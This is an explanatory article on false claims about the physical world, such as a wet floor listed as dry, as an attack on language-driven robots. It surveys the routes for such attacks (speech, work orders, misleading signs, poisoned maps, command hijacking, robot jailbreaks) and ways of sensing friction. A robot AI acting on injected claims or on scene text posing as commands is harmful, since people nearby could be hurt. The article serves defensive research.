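# False Claims About the Physical World as an Attack on Robots

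## What a false physical claim is and how it reaches a robot

A physical-context claim is a statement, in words or in data, about the state of the world around a robot, such as how much grip a floor has, how heavy a load is, or whether a pan is hot. Robots that take language input depend on these claims because their sensors miss a lot and people naturally tell a machine what it needs to know. A false claim can come from an attacker or from someone who is mistaken, and the robot may act on it in either case.

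Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor that a cleaner has just mopped. The floor is wet, but one entry in the information the robot works from lists it as dry. The robot plans to take the turn at the end of the corridor at its usual speed, and it slides. Nobody asked it to do anything dangerous. If its operator gave it a rule to slow down on wet floors, it did not break that rule, because the floor was dry according to its information.

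*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, explains why this kind of failure is possible. The same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another, and reasoning in language leaves out the forces and friction that make the difference. For example, a robot may turn safely at walking pace on dry vinyl but could slip if the floor is wet, and no one could find that fault by reading the plan without also knowing about the floor.

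### From a sentence to a motion

Researchers call a robot of this kind an embodied agent, meaning an AI system that acts through a body such as a robot arm, a walking robot or a vehicle. Many embodied agents have two main parts, a planner and a controller. The planner is a language model, or a vision-language model that also reads images, and it turns a task and a scene description into a sequence of actions. The controller is the fast, low-level software that turns those actions into forces and motion. In the corridor, the planner picks the route and perhaps the speed, and the controller works out how hard each wheel or foot pushes against the floor.

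Some robots have no separate planner and instead use a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and outputs robot motion directly. *Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, describes such models as combining several kinds of sensor input, including camera images and sound.

A planner that is purely a language model cannot sense its surroundings, so other software writes it a description of the scene, called the state text. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this text into four parts: the objects present and their attributes, the relations between them, what the robot can do with them at this stage of the task, and feedback on how earlier actions went. Perception software writes some of this, and a map of labelled places, a task tracker and the software that executes actions supply the rest. The condition of the floor would be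 an attribute in the first part, one short entry among many.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include seven of the same researchers, describes the route from input to motion as a loop. It has three inputs: the user's task, the robot's memory and other stored or retrieved context, and current sensor readings. Together they produce a structured picture of the world. From that picture the model reasons, plans and issues an action, which changes the state of the robot's body and then of the physical world. The next observation starts the loop again. The false entry about the floor usually sits in the memory or in the picture of the world, or in the task if it came with the order. The robot will still slide even if every later step works as designed. In a vision-language-action model, the picture, the reasoning and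 the plan may never exist in readable form, so an investigator may be unable to look up what the robot took the floor to be.

The loop includes a correction. Proprioception (a robot's sensing of its own joints, motors and body motion) can register a slipping foot or wheel, but only after the robot has started sliding.

A false claim can also fail after it changes the robot's plan, for example if a closed door stops the robot before it reaches the wet patch. Researchers therefore measure both planning-level success, the share of trials in which an attack changes the plan, and execution-level success, the share in which the intended change also happens in the world.

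### How a claim gets in

Speech is the most open route. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) names Unitree's Go2 robot dog and various humanoid robots as machines whose makers intend people to talk to them. Speech-to-text software transcribes what the microphone picks up, and the transcript goes into the model's input with the camera image and the current task. The paper distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, the operator's voice and everyone else's share a single transcript. In the second, upstream software labels who is speaking. In the third, the operator gives orders through a separate trusted text channel, and the transcript holds only the other voices. Under the first arrangement, a visitor's remark about the floor reaches the model in the same form as the operator's order, with very little record of who or what produced it (its provenance).

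Work orders contain claims as well as tasks. A cleaning or delivery ticket may well have a field for the condition of the floor, and someone may have filled it in hours earlier or without seeing the corridor. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat the user's task channel as the only interface with explicit authority to tell the robot what to do. A claim in a work order gets that authority too, although a person who is allowed to assign a task does not necessarily know the condition of the floor.

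A false sign or label can mislead a robot even when its camera works perfectly, because the words really are there. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* studies this kind of attack, as does *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which considers a visitor who puts misleading printed labels around a home. The robot's perception software mistakes a label for the object it names and records the error in the robot's spatial memory. The robot then heads for the wrong object for the rest of the episode, even after it has moved away from the label.

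If several robots in a building share a map that falsely lists a corridor as dry, the false claim reaches every robot that reads that entry, and nobody has to repeat it. The survey by Liu and colleagues notes that injected text often loses its effect when the input disappears, whereas a robot can repeatedly retrieve text stored in its memory as experience.

Robots may also rely on reports from other machines. A floor scrubber may log that it has finished drying a corridor, and a delivery robot may use that log to plan. The log could be wrong because the scrubber is faulty, an attacker controls it, or it dried a different corridor. According to the survey, a robot that receives such a message needs to know who issued it, whether that machine had the authority to make the claim, and whether independent evidence supports it. The robot can't establish any of this from the message's plausibility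 alone.

The last route is the robot's own state text. Even if the camera picks up the shine on the floor and the perception software correctly classes it as wet, a stale cache or a tampered record can put the old value back. The state text can also be wrong about the robot's own work, for instance when the feedback lists a step as complete but the robot never finished it.

Researchers have studied some of these routes much more than others. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected for the survey up to August 2026, 29 involve cameras and other sensors, 15 the user's instructions, and 10 signs and other meaningful objects in the scene. Only four cover the robot's structured picture of the world, four cover messages between robots, and two cover memory and retrieved context. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure academic attention and are a poor guide to how often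 attacks happen.

### Five attacks on one corridor

A false claim is easy to confuse with four other attacks that can cause the same fall. The table distinguishes them by what the attacker acts on.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What stays true | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False physical-context claim | A statement about the surroundings that the robot works from | The user's task, the floor itself and, as a rule, the raw sensor readings | A record lists the wet floor as dry |
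| Request for a harmful act | The task | The description of the scene, the sensor readings, the floor | A user asks the robot to knock somebody over |
| Injected command | The orders, by adding one from a source with no right to give it | The user's own task, the facts about the floor, the sensor readings | A sign orders the robot off its route |
| Spoofed sensor | The raw signal that reaches a camera, microphone or range finder | The user's task and the floor | A projected light hides the shine of the water |
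| Real change to the surroundings | The physical world | The user's task and fresh sensor readings; older records go out of date | Somebody pours water on a dry floor |

Robot jailbreaking tries to get robots to carry out harmful requests. RoboPAIR, the best-known example, automates the search for prompts that lead simulated and real robots to behave unsafely. In these attacks the request itself is harmful, so a model that recognises the harm can refuse.

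Injected commands are closer to false claims, since both can appear on a sign. In CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI), researchers placed optimised text in the scene, and models steering simulated drones and a small robot car followed it as an instruction, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. Whether a sign makes a claim or gives a command depends on its wording. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) sorts 20 test texts into four categories, including texts that pose as ordinary place labels and texts that pose as orders from an operator or a safety authority. A label that misdescribes a place is a false claim, while an order is a command whether or not anything in it is false. Some texts do both, and the distinction is of limited use for them.

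The two physical cases are real changes to objects or scenes and false stimuli fed to sensors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large AI models, classes the first under visual manipulation and the second under signal manipulation. Its examples of visual manipulation include objects an attacker shaped so that a gripper cannot hold them firmly. A layout can also be hazardous when no one has made a false claim about it. *EnvTrap* (2026) collects such cases, including an ordinary instruction that ends with a heat-sensitive object in a hot pan.

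The table sorts attacks by where the falsehood begins, but attacks from different rows can look the same at later stages. A spoofed camera puts a false entry in the state text, and the planner then handles it as if someone had typed it in. If a dry floor gets wet, yesterday's correct record of it becomes false, even though nobody entered a false claim. Knowing where the falsehood began helps anyone who wants to stop it there, but it makes much less difference to how the controller behaves.

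### An unsettled name

"Physical context manipulation" is not the established term for this kind of attack. Failure-First, a project that tests language models with adversarial prompts, uses the label for five of its 31 robot scenarios. Its overview defines the label as manipulation of the environment that corrupts a model's reasoning about its situation, which seems to include moving real objects. Failure-First's *Report 49* defines it as "environmental context falsification", which sounds more like lying. When the project published the overview, it had not yet run the scenarios on any vision-language-action model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers. Its summary of attack types lists spoofed sensors and poisoned memory but has no separate entry for false statements about the surroundings.

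The closest published term is environment state-text injection, from the paper by Liu and colleagues on planner integrity. Their attacker can change a few existing entries in the state text, but cannot add new instructions or alter the user's instruction, the planner, the software that executes the plan or the real world. Planners in their tests adopted the altered entries in most trials. The term is narrower than "false physical claim" because it leaves open how the falsehood got into the state text, but broader because it covers an object's location or the stage of a task as well as the grip of a floor.

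Conceptual deception is less closely related. *BadRobot* (2024) uses the term for attacks that exploit a model's failure to notice that differently worded actions can have much the same consequences. The attacker rewords a harmful act without misstating any facts, whereas in the wet floor example the act keeps its ordinary name and the facts are wrong.

### Mistakes, lies and the direction of the error

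A cleaner who forgets to update the log and an attacker who edits it leave the same false entry, and the robot slips either way. Liu and colleagues' survey makes the same point about a robot that fails to detect an obstacle. This is a safety failure if it comes from ordinary misperception, and also a security failure if somebody designed a pattern to cause it, though the collision may be identical. A filter for hostile wording would catch neither an honest mistake nor a well-made lie, but checking the floor itself could catch both.

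Deliberate false claims still do damage more often than honest errors, which fall more or less at random and many of which do no harm. An attacker can pick the corridor that ends in stairs and make sure the map and the work order agree. So coping well with ordinary bad data doesn't show that a robot can cope with an adversary.

A false claim can make a robot too bold, as when a wet floor is listed as dry, or too cautious, as when a dry floor is listed as wet. An overcautious robot may crawl, take a detour or refuse to move. Steinberg and Gal found that short false safety alerts were enough to make language models in a simulated home robot stop work. Such caution can do harm when the robot is carrying something urgent or stops in a doorway. For some properties, it is unclear which error is the cautious one. A robot that underestimates a box's weight may lift it too fast and drop it, while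 one that overestimates the weight may grip hard enough to crush it.

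## How a statement about the floor changes a robot's motion

Researchers and at least one manufacturer have given robots inputs that let them act on what people know about the ground. These inputs accept wrong values as easily as right ones, so a false statement about a floor can change how a robot moves.

### From a description to a gait

In *LANCAR* (Shek, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a human observer describes the ground to a four-legged robot in ordinary words. The robot's sensors directly observe properties such as the tilt of its body, and the observer's description supplies what the sensors cannot observe directly, such as the grip of the terrain.

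The observer may name physical properties, such as low friction, or just describe the scene, such as a concrete road in heavy rain. GPT-4 then answers a multiple-choice question about each of four properties of the ground: friction, stiffness, damping (how quickly it absorbs motion) and restitution (how much it bounces things back). The choices are five levels from very low to very high. Software encodes each answer as five digits, with a one at the chosen level and zeros elsewhere, so very low friction becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. It adds these digits to the readings from the robot's own sensors and passes the combined list to the walking policy, a function that has learned by trial and error in simulation to turn such a list into target angles for the joints.

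The policy receives only the digits, not the observer's words or any indication of who described the terrain or how sure they were. In the version that worked best, the policy is linear, so each input adds its own weighted share to every joint target. Moving the 1 from the position for very low friction to the position for high friction therefore shifts the targets by a fixed amount, whatever the feet and gyroscopes register. The shift lasts for the whole run because Shek and colleagues assumed that the terrain stays the same and kept the description fixed. Leaving friction out of the description also affects the motion, because their prompt instructs GPT-4 to assume medium friction in that case.

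Shek and colleagues asked people for descriptions rather than orders because they thought that a person steering a well-trained policy directly might disrupt it, whereas a description would add information and leave the policy in control of walking. This is a sensible way to use human help, but it also means that someone with no right to command the robot could alter its gait, as long as the system accepted their description of the terrain.

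Shek and colleagues trained the policy on eight simulated terrains, using descriptions that a language model wrote from the simulator's true values, and tested it on ten others with 16 runs each. The robot earned reward for walking far in a straight line. Descriptions raised the average reward modestly compared with a policy that received none, by 7.3% for descriptions of physical properties and 7.5% for descriptions of a scene. On an icy mountain road, however, the policy with a description earned about 12,200 points, while the one without earned about 13,100 and a variant that received only zeros in place of terrain information earned about 16,300. Accurate descriptions therefore didn't reliably help on slippery ground, where they should have mattered most. Shek and colleagues suspect that the range of training terrains was too narrow. All the test descriptions matched their terrain and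 the study used no real robot, so it shows how a statement can change the robot's gait but not how much harm a false one would do.

### A friction value from a camera image

*Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots using Vision Language Models* (Peng, Baek and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach a year later, but used a vision-language model instead of a human observer and the friction coefficient, μ, instead of the five levels. The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force two surfaces can exert on each other, divided by the force pressing them together. Robots with wheels on the ends of their legs depend on continuous rolling contact and have few ways to recover from a slip, so Peng and colleagues wanted them to adjust before they reached a slippery patch.

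In this system, a camera photographs the ground, and software compares the photograph with a reference collection of 129 images of walkable surfaces and 94 text entries that give friction coefficients for pairs of materials. The software sends the photograph and the closest matches to GPT-4o, which returns an estimate of the friction coefficient μ. The driving policy receives this estimate as an input, along with the wheel speed, the tilt of the body and the user's command. GPT-4o takes about five seconds per estimate and the policy chooses a new wheel speed 50 times a second, so the policy may make about 250 decisions using a single estimate.

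The estimates were rough. On a standard set of photographs, the method did slightly worse than a vision network that Peng and colleagues had trained for the task. But when water or oil was added to a surface, GPT-4o lowered its estimate, whereas the vision network rated an oily surface as having more grip than a dry one.

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment on estimation error that is in effect also a test of false claims. In simulation, they gave the policy a constant friction value and varied the actual friction between 0.5 and 1.5. When the policy's value was too high, the policy drove too aggressively and the robot fell more often. When the value was too low, the robot drove cautiously and stayed upright, but followed its intended path less accurately. This happened even though they had trained the policy with random errors in the estimate to make it more tolerant. The lowest friction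 they tested, 0.5, still gives a fair amount of grip, so the experiment didn't include anything like a slick wet floor.

They also built a physical test rig, a wheeled inverted pendulum that is much simpler than a full wheeled-legged robot. The rig completed all 17 runs across five surfaces when its controller used the friction estimate. With a standard controller that lacked the estimate, it completed 12 of 14 runs, and both failures were on the most slippery combination of wheel and surface. These results are good evidence that a correct friction value helps on real hardware. The evidence on falls after a wrong value comes from the simulation.

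### Ground settings in a commercial robot

Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, also has a setting for the friction coefficient of the terrain, which the company's *Protocol Documentation* for developers describes as a "user hint." The value must be positive, and the robot changes any out-of-range value to the nearest allowed one. Boston Dynamics suggests values between 0.4 and 0.8, and the default is 0.8.

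Spot's default friction value is at the high-grip end of the suggested range, so without a hint the robot already operates as if the floor were dry. A false claim that the floor is dry does harm only if it replaces a lower value or keeps someone from entering one. The clamp can stop an absurd value but not a plausible one that is wrong for the floor. Even 0.4, the lowest suggested value, is four times too high for a floor with a μ of 0.1.

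Operators can use other settings in the same documentation to describe physical conditions to Spot. One setting indicates that the ground is a metal grate, which makes the robot filter noise out of its perception data more aggressively. Another allows Spot to cross large areas for which its cameras return no depth data, which it would otherwise treat as cliffs. An operator can also enter an outside force for the robot to expect, so that it leans into the force, and Boston Dynamics warns that incorrect information can make the robot fall over. A calibration routine provides a check on loads by estimating how much extra weight Spot is carrying and reporting a mismatch with the payload that the operator registered.

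Boston Dynamics' *Hazard Avoidance* describes a separate service that lets software mark areas near the Spot robot. Each entry has a shape, a location, a confidence between 0 and 1, and one of seven types. For ice, Boston Dynamics suggests a type that keeps Spot from placing any foot on the area. For puddles and spills that aren't dangerous, it suggests a type that adds only a small penalty to routes across the area, so Spot may still walk through. Spot's behaviour on a wet floor therefore depends on which type a person or program selected. An entry can also carry a readable label such as "spill", which is used for debugging and doesn't affect the motion.

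One of the seven types clears earlier hazards from an area and marks it as a good place to walk. It is the service's closest equivalent to a statement that a floor is dry. A program that applied it to the mopped corridor because of a false report would erase a correct warning. Warnings also expire, and Boston Dynamics recommends resubmitting them two to ten times a second for as long as the hazard remains. If the program that reports the wet floor crashes, its warning soon disappears and Spot treats the corridor as ordinary floor again. False hazards can also stop the robot, since too many strict entries can block every route or leave Spot unable to move at all. Boston Dynamics states that the service is not a safety system.

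A stored map can also include a friction value. Boston Dynamics' *Release Notes* say that version 4.0.0 removed a separate friction field from the route segments of Spot's maps. Boston Dynamics now directs developers to set speed limits for those segments in the general movement settings, which also include the friction hint.

These inputs are fields in a programming interface, so a visitor's remark that the floor is dry has no effect on them unless the owner has connected software that turns such remarks into settings. That software could be a planner that reads a cleaning log and fills in the friction hint. Spot's own hazard detection, which has used large general-purpose AI models since version 4.1, already reports what it finds through the hazard service.

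### Stopping on a floor that is not dry

A worked example shows what a wrong value can cost in metres. Suppose the hospital delivery robot is driving at speed v when somebody steps into the corridor. It keeps going for a reaction time t and then brakes with a deceleration a:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

The robot decelerates at the rate the controller commands or the maximum rate that friction with the floor allows, whichever is smaller. On a level floor, friction can exert a force of at most μ times the robot's weight. Dividing by the robot's mass gives a maximum deceleration of μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels, so this maximum is the same for a heavy robot and a light one with the same wheels.

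For example, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s might have a reaction time of 0.2 s and a commanded braking of 2.0 m/s². A dry floor with a μ of 0.8 could supply almost 8 m/s², so the robot brakes at the commanded rate. It travels 0.30 m before it brakes and 0.56 m while braking, about 0.86 m in total. On a very slippery floor with a μ of 0.1, friction can supply at most 0.98 m/s², so braking takes 1.15 m and the total rises to about 1.45 m.

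Suppose the robot begins to stop when a person is 1.0 m away, at the edge of its protective zone. On the dry floor it stops 0.14 m short of the person. On the slippery floor it needs 1.45 m to stop, so it is still moving at about 0.9 m/s when it reaches the spot where the person was standing.

The water lengthens the stopping distance, and the false claim keeps the robot from allowing for it. With the right friction value, the robot's software could solve the same formula for speed and find that slowing by about a fifth, to about 1.2 m/s, would let the robot stop within 1.0 m. The claim doesn't affect braking if the real floor can still supply the commanded 2.0 m/s², which requires a μ of at least about 0.2.

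Turning also requires grip. A robot following a bend of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and it slides if that is more than μg. At 1.5 m/s, a bend with a radius of 1 m takes 2.25 m/s², more than twice what the slippery floor can provide. To stay on course, the robot would have to slow to about 1.0 m/s for the turn at the end of the corridor, which is slower than the straight part requires. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the wheels use all the available grip, and a locked, sliding wheel usually has less.

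For a walking robot, the same limit applies to each foot. The foot pushes down on the floor and also sideways, to drive the body forward or slow it, and it slips if the sideways force divided by the downward force exceeds μ. If the force runs straight along the leg, this ratio is the tangent of the leg's angle from the vertical. With a μ of 0.8, the leg can slant by about 39 degrees before the foot slips, and with a μ of 0.1 by less than 6. A stride that is safe on dry vinyl can therefore be several times too long for a wet floor. The robot may detect the slip and correct itself. A US patent, *Slip handling and ground friction estimation for robots* (2023), describes a method in which the robot starts with a friction value it has received and adjusts it for each foot according to how fast that foot is moving over the ground.

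### Planners and end-to-end models

How reliably a false claim about the floor causes a wrong speed or stride depends on how the robot works. If a planner chooses the speed, the claim affects it directly. For example, the planner reads a false entry listing the floor as dry and picks 1.5 m/s, and the controller accurately carries out that choice.

Planners that set grip force have the same weakness. A two-finger gripper holds an object up by friction, and each finger must press with a force of at least the object's weight divided by 2μ. If a record lists a 2 kg box as 1 kg, a planner using this formula will set half the required force, and the box will slip out unless the planner includes a safety factor of at least two.

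LANCAR and the system by Peng and colleagues have no planner that chooses a speed, and their policies learned to move by trial and error. A claim about the floor can still directly affect how the robot moves, because each policy has an input reserved for friction and learned to use it in training. A vision-language-action model generally receives all its text as one instruction, so an extra sentence about the world may have an effect that nobody designed.

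Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, tested how irrelevant text affects five of these models in simulation. Some of the added text consisted of random phrases unrelated to the task. The rest was closer to the commands the models had trained on: an arbitrary fact about an object, the location of an object not involved in the command, or an order the robot could not carry out. The researchers placed the text before the command and after it, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three of the models completed. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and Habitat 2.0 simulates a robot that finds and moves objects around a home.

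| Model and tasks | Command alone | With a short random phrase | With a fact about an object | With the location of another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 77.5 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 25.5 |
| π0, LIBERO-Goal | 91.5 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 55.6 |
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 97.5 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 85.9 |
| LLARP, Habitat 2.0 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 46.2 |

Only some of the models fit Moskalenko and colleagues' description of them as relatively robust to random text, with losses within 10%. OpenVLA lost 34 points on LIBERO-Goal to a random phrase of three to five words, and more to longer phrases. Of these additions, the fact about an object is closest to a physical-context claim. It lowered scores by 4 to 47 points across all the models and task sets.

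A failed task doesn't show that the model understood the added sentence, though. None of the added facts were relevant to the task, so the right response was always to ignore them. The models' performance also dropped by about 20% in most cases when people rephrased the original command, which suggests that unfamiliar wording disrupts them whatever it means. A success rate also doesn't show what the robot did when it failed. It may have stopped, picked up the wrong object or swung its arm into something.

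None of these tests involved floors, or a false statement that should have changed how the robot moved. A vision-language-action model given a false entry about the corridor might ignore it or fail in some unrelated way. It would speed up because of the entry only if it had learned a link between words about floors and how fast to drive. Several of these models are built on language models, whose training text certainly mentioned wet floors. But the robot training consists largely of commands paired with demonstrations, and unless some of those commands mention the state of the floor, it teaches the model little about how to respond to such an entry. A model that reacts erratically can still injure somebody, but an attacker would find it hard to predict how. A planner that chooses 1.5 m/s because the entry describes the floor as dry makes the error the attacker wants.

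## What a robot can measure about a floor, and when

A robot that has accepted a false entry listing a wet floor as dry may still discover the error, because its wheels or feet touch the real floor. But most of the good evidence about grip comes from contact, and even contact gives little information until a wheel or foot is close to sliding. Cameras can provide weaker evidence earlier.

### Friction belongs to two surfaces

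A friction coefficient describes a pair of surfaces, such as a rubber tyre and wet vinyl, rather than the floor alone, and it changes if either surface does. *Role of Friction Estimation in Quadrupedal Locomotion MPC* (Maleeq, 2025) notes that measuring it requires a sensor at the point of contact, which many robots lack. Grip can also vary within a single step, as in Maleeq's example of a sewer where a robot meets a puddle, broken concrete and slippery mould close together. Yet four-legged robots usually rely on a friction value recorded when their map was made.

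Friction is awkward to measure even in a laboratory. *Walking on Roofs* (2026) describes a test of the rubber feet on Unitree's Go2 robot dog. A robot arm pressed a foot against a roof tile with a force of 60 newtons, about the average load on one foot while the robot walks, and dragged it 10 cm. This gave the dynamic coefficient of friction, which applies once a surface is already sliding. To avoid slipping, a walking robot needs the static coefficient, which determines when sliding starts, but the researchers couldn't measure it reliably because the soft, hollow foot gradually deformed before it slipped.

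*Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) reports reference friction values for five indoor surfaces, measured with a drag-sled tribometer, which pulls a test pad across the floor. The values were 0.845 for carpet, 0.50 for a vinyl sheet, 0.42 for melamine board, 0.39 for concrete, and 0.15 for concrete under a mixture of body wash and baby oil. Few people would guess by looking that the concrete had less grip than the vinyl. On the soapy concrete, the standard deviation was 0.08, more than half the measured value. A friction figure in a building's records therefore describes how some other object gripped the floor at an earlier time, and it may be imprecise.

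### Why an uneventful trip proves little

A wheel or foot slips only when the sideways force on it, divided by the force pressing it down, exceeds the friction coefficient μ. If it doesn't slip, the robot learns only that μ is at least as large as that ratio. Once it slides, the sideways force is at its limit, so the same ratio gives the dynamic coefficient.

The delivery robot in the braking example needs a μ of about 0.2 to brake at 2.0 m/s². If it stops without slipping, μ is at least 0.2, but it could be 0.25 or 0.8. If the robot normally speeds up and slows down at only 0.5 m/s², it needs a μ of only about 0.05, so it won't slip even on a very slippery floor with a μ of 0.1. A week of gentle deliveries would be consistent with the false entry. The robot would get its first evidence against that entry when somebody stepped into the corridor and it braked hard.

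Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* that a legged robot's recorded motion contains little information about friction unless the robot slips.

The lower bound is still useful because a robot only needs to know whether the floor can supply the force its next manoeuvre requires, not the exact value of μ. If the robot stops at 2.0 m/s² without sliding, that shows it can do so again on the same patch, provided nobody has mopped it since, but not whether it can on the next patch.

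### Estimating friction from a walk

Kim and colleagues developed a method for the four-legged robot HOUND, from the Korean university KAIST, to estimate floor friction without a sensor in the foot. Every hundredth of a second, software records the joint angles, motor torques, body motion and estimated foot speeds, and keeps the latest half-second of data. A physics model predicts how the robot should have moved during that half-second for a given friction coefficient, and an optimiser adjusts the coefficient until the prediction fits the record. The researchers capped each calculation at a tenth of a second.

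A large error in the starting value can defeat this procedure. Suppose the model's friction coefficient starts at 0.8, but the real foot is sliding on a floor where it is 0.19. The simulated foot may stay still at both 0.8 and 0.79, so a small change in the coefficient doesn't change the prediction. The optimiser needs a change in the prediction to correct the coefficient, so it leaves the value at 0.8. A false claim that a wet floor is dry can cause this failure, and the further the claim is from the truth, the more likely the optimiser is to get stuck.

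Kim and colleagues solved this by softening the sharp boundary between sticking and sliding in the part of the calculation that decides how to adjust μ, so that a small change always has some effect. They sent the robot back and forth between ground with a μ of 1.0 and acrylic boards dusted with boric acid powder, where μ was 0.19. They measured the 0.19 by pulling the standing robot with a spring scale until it began to slip. They then reran the estimation on the same recording from 20 starting values between 0.05 and 1.0. The softened version found the low friction from the whole range, while the ordinary version often failed when its starting value was far too high. Kim and colleagues plot their estimates but don't give an average error, so the accuracy is hard to quantify.

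The method also depends on a good deal of slipping. With the published settings, the software updates its estimate only when the average sliding speed exceeds about 0.29 m/s, and it resets the estimate to 0.8 after half a second without that much sliding. The reset makes sense on mixed ground, where the robot would otherwise carry a low value from one wet patch across a dry building. It could cause trouble in a corridor that is wet from end to end. If a controller responded to the low estimate with gentler steps, the slipping would stop, the estimate would return to 0.8 half a second later, and the robot would go back to the longer steps that made it slip. Kim and colleagues didn't feed their estimate to the controller, so they didn't test this.

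If the half-second window has to fill with sliding data before the estimate settles, the delay could reach about 0.6 s, including calculation time. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time, most of the 1.0 m the delivery robot had in the braking example.

### Revising a starting value

The patented method in *Slip handling and ground friction estimation for robots* starts with a friction value that an operator chooses, then adjusts it without an optimiser. While a foot is on the ground, software compares the foot's speed with a threshold as often as every 3 milliseconds, or about 33 times in a step lasting a tenth of a second. The threshold is slightly above zero because the joint readings are noisy.

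Suppose the friction estimate starts at 0.8, and a foot begins to slide when the controller is using a sideways force of 0.3 times the downward force. In the patent's example, the controller uses up to about 90% of the estimated friction, so the software divides 0.3 by 0.9 and immediately lowers the estimate for that foot to about 0.33. The estimate keeps falling while the foot slides, and it falls faster when the foot slides faster, up to a fixed maximum rate. The robot uses the lowest estimate among the feet on the ground, so one foot slipping in a puddle is enough to lower the estimate for the whole robot. The controller can then choose shorter strides and a slower rhythm.

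A false claim that the floor is dry would mislead the robot only until it first detected a slip. The design in the patent doesn't prevent that slip, and the patent reports no trials, so it is unclear how far a foot typically slides before the correction takes effect.

A friction estimate that is too low can last much longer than one that is too high. When a foot isn't slipping, the software raises the estimate only if the controller has been using nearly all the friction the estimate allows. A robot that starts with a false estimate of 0.2 and walks gently never gets close to that limit, so the estimate stays at 0.2.

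Grip on soft or loose ground, such as mud or gravel, is variable and unpredictable, so the patent allows the software to stop estimating it and use a nominal value from a user or a higher-level system. The robot may then rely on a supplied value for some of the ground where it most needs a measurement.

### Sensing in the foot

Both methods infer slipping from the estimated motion of the foot, and errors in that estimate can hide a small slip. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) put eight pressure sensors and a motion sensor in the foot itself, inside a rubber pad that weighs 65 g, compared with 51 g for the original foot of Unitree's Go1 robot dog. They trained a model only on recordings of firm footing, because slips are dangerous and hard to collect in quantity. The model flags a slip when the readings depart further from the firm-footing pattern than 99.5% of the firm-footing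 readings did.

In a test of SlipSense, the robot trotted at up to 0.3 m/s between a laboratory floor with a μ of about 0.8 and a vinyl sheet sprayed with lubricant, with a μ of about 0.1. SlipSense correctly classified 85.9% of more than 200 footfalls, compared with 69.3% for a detector that relied on foot speed. The speed detector missed many small slips and also raised false alarms on the good floor, partly because it misclassified landing impacts as slips. The 30 smallest slips that each detector caught averaged 24 mm for SlipSense and 81 mm for the speed detector.

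Catching a slip after 24 mm leaves much more time to recover than catching it after 81 mm. However, SlipSense got about one footfall in seven wrong, and the robot was moving at a fifth of the delivery robot's speed. The researchers evaluated it on only the front-left foot and had not yet connected the detector to the controller. SlipSense also detects only whether the foot is slipping, and the researchers list estimating μ as future work.

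Touch-sensing feet are less developed for humanoid robots than for robots with more legs. According to *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, only a few studies have built them for humanoids. Humanoids are heavier and have fewer legs to share the load, so the sensors in each foot have to survive larger impacts and sideways forces.

### Testing the floor on purpose

A robot can also slip slightly on purpose to measure a floor before an emergency. Komarraju and colleagues did this with a 40 kg robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The robot drove at full speed and reversed direction every two seconds on each of the five surfaces, while the researchers compared its wheel speed with its body speed. The body changed direction about 0.03 s after the wheels did on carpet, and about half a second after they did on the soapy floor.

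Adding up the mismatch between wheel and body speed gave a measure of slipping that closely tracked the tribometer's friction readings. A straight line through the five averages had an R² of 0.978, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the researchers judged the line on the same five points they used to fit it, so the result doesn't show how well it would predict the friction of a sixth floor. They also trained a classifier that identified the surface with 97.1% balanced accuracy, which weights each surface equally. The classifier could choose only among the five floors it had already encountered, so it would label a freshly mopped floor as one of them.

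Komarraju and colleagues measured the robot's speed with motion-capture cameras around the room. Wheel sensors alone can't measure it, because a spinning wheel gives the same reading whether or not the robot is moving. They propose replacing the cameras with the robot's own camera or laser scanner. That would be practical in a hospital, but it may be less accurate, and both kinds of sensor work poorly in glossy corridors.

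Full-speed reversals would be dangerous in a corridor with patients, but the test is much milder at low speed. If the delivery robot brakes at 2.0 m/s² from 0.3 m/s, it stops in about 2.3 cm on a floor with enough grip and in about 4.6 cm on a floor with a μ of 0.1. The extra 2.3 cm is harmless, but the robot has to be able to measure it. If it can, it learns whether that patch of floor has enough grip for its emergency braking. It would have to repeat this slow test wherever the floor might have changed, and a robot carrying something urgent may not have the time.

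A four-legged robot can test the ground with one foot while it stands on the other three. Two studies aimed at planetary exploration already use this posture. In *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026), a leg pushes straight down into the ground at 8 cm/s while at least three others carry the robot's weight, and the robot estimates the resistance from its motor signals. *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (2026) describes a similar gait, in which operators can set the angle, speed and duration of the push. Both methods measure the strength of loose ground. To measure grip on a vinyl floor, the foot has to push sideways, like the roof-tile foot, because pushing down gives no information about grip.

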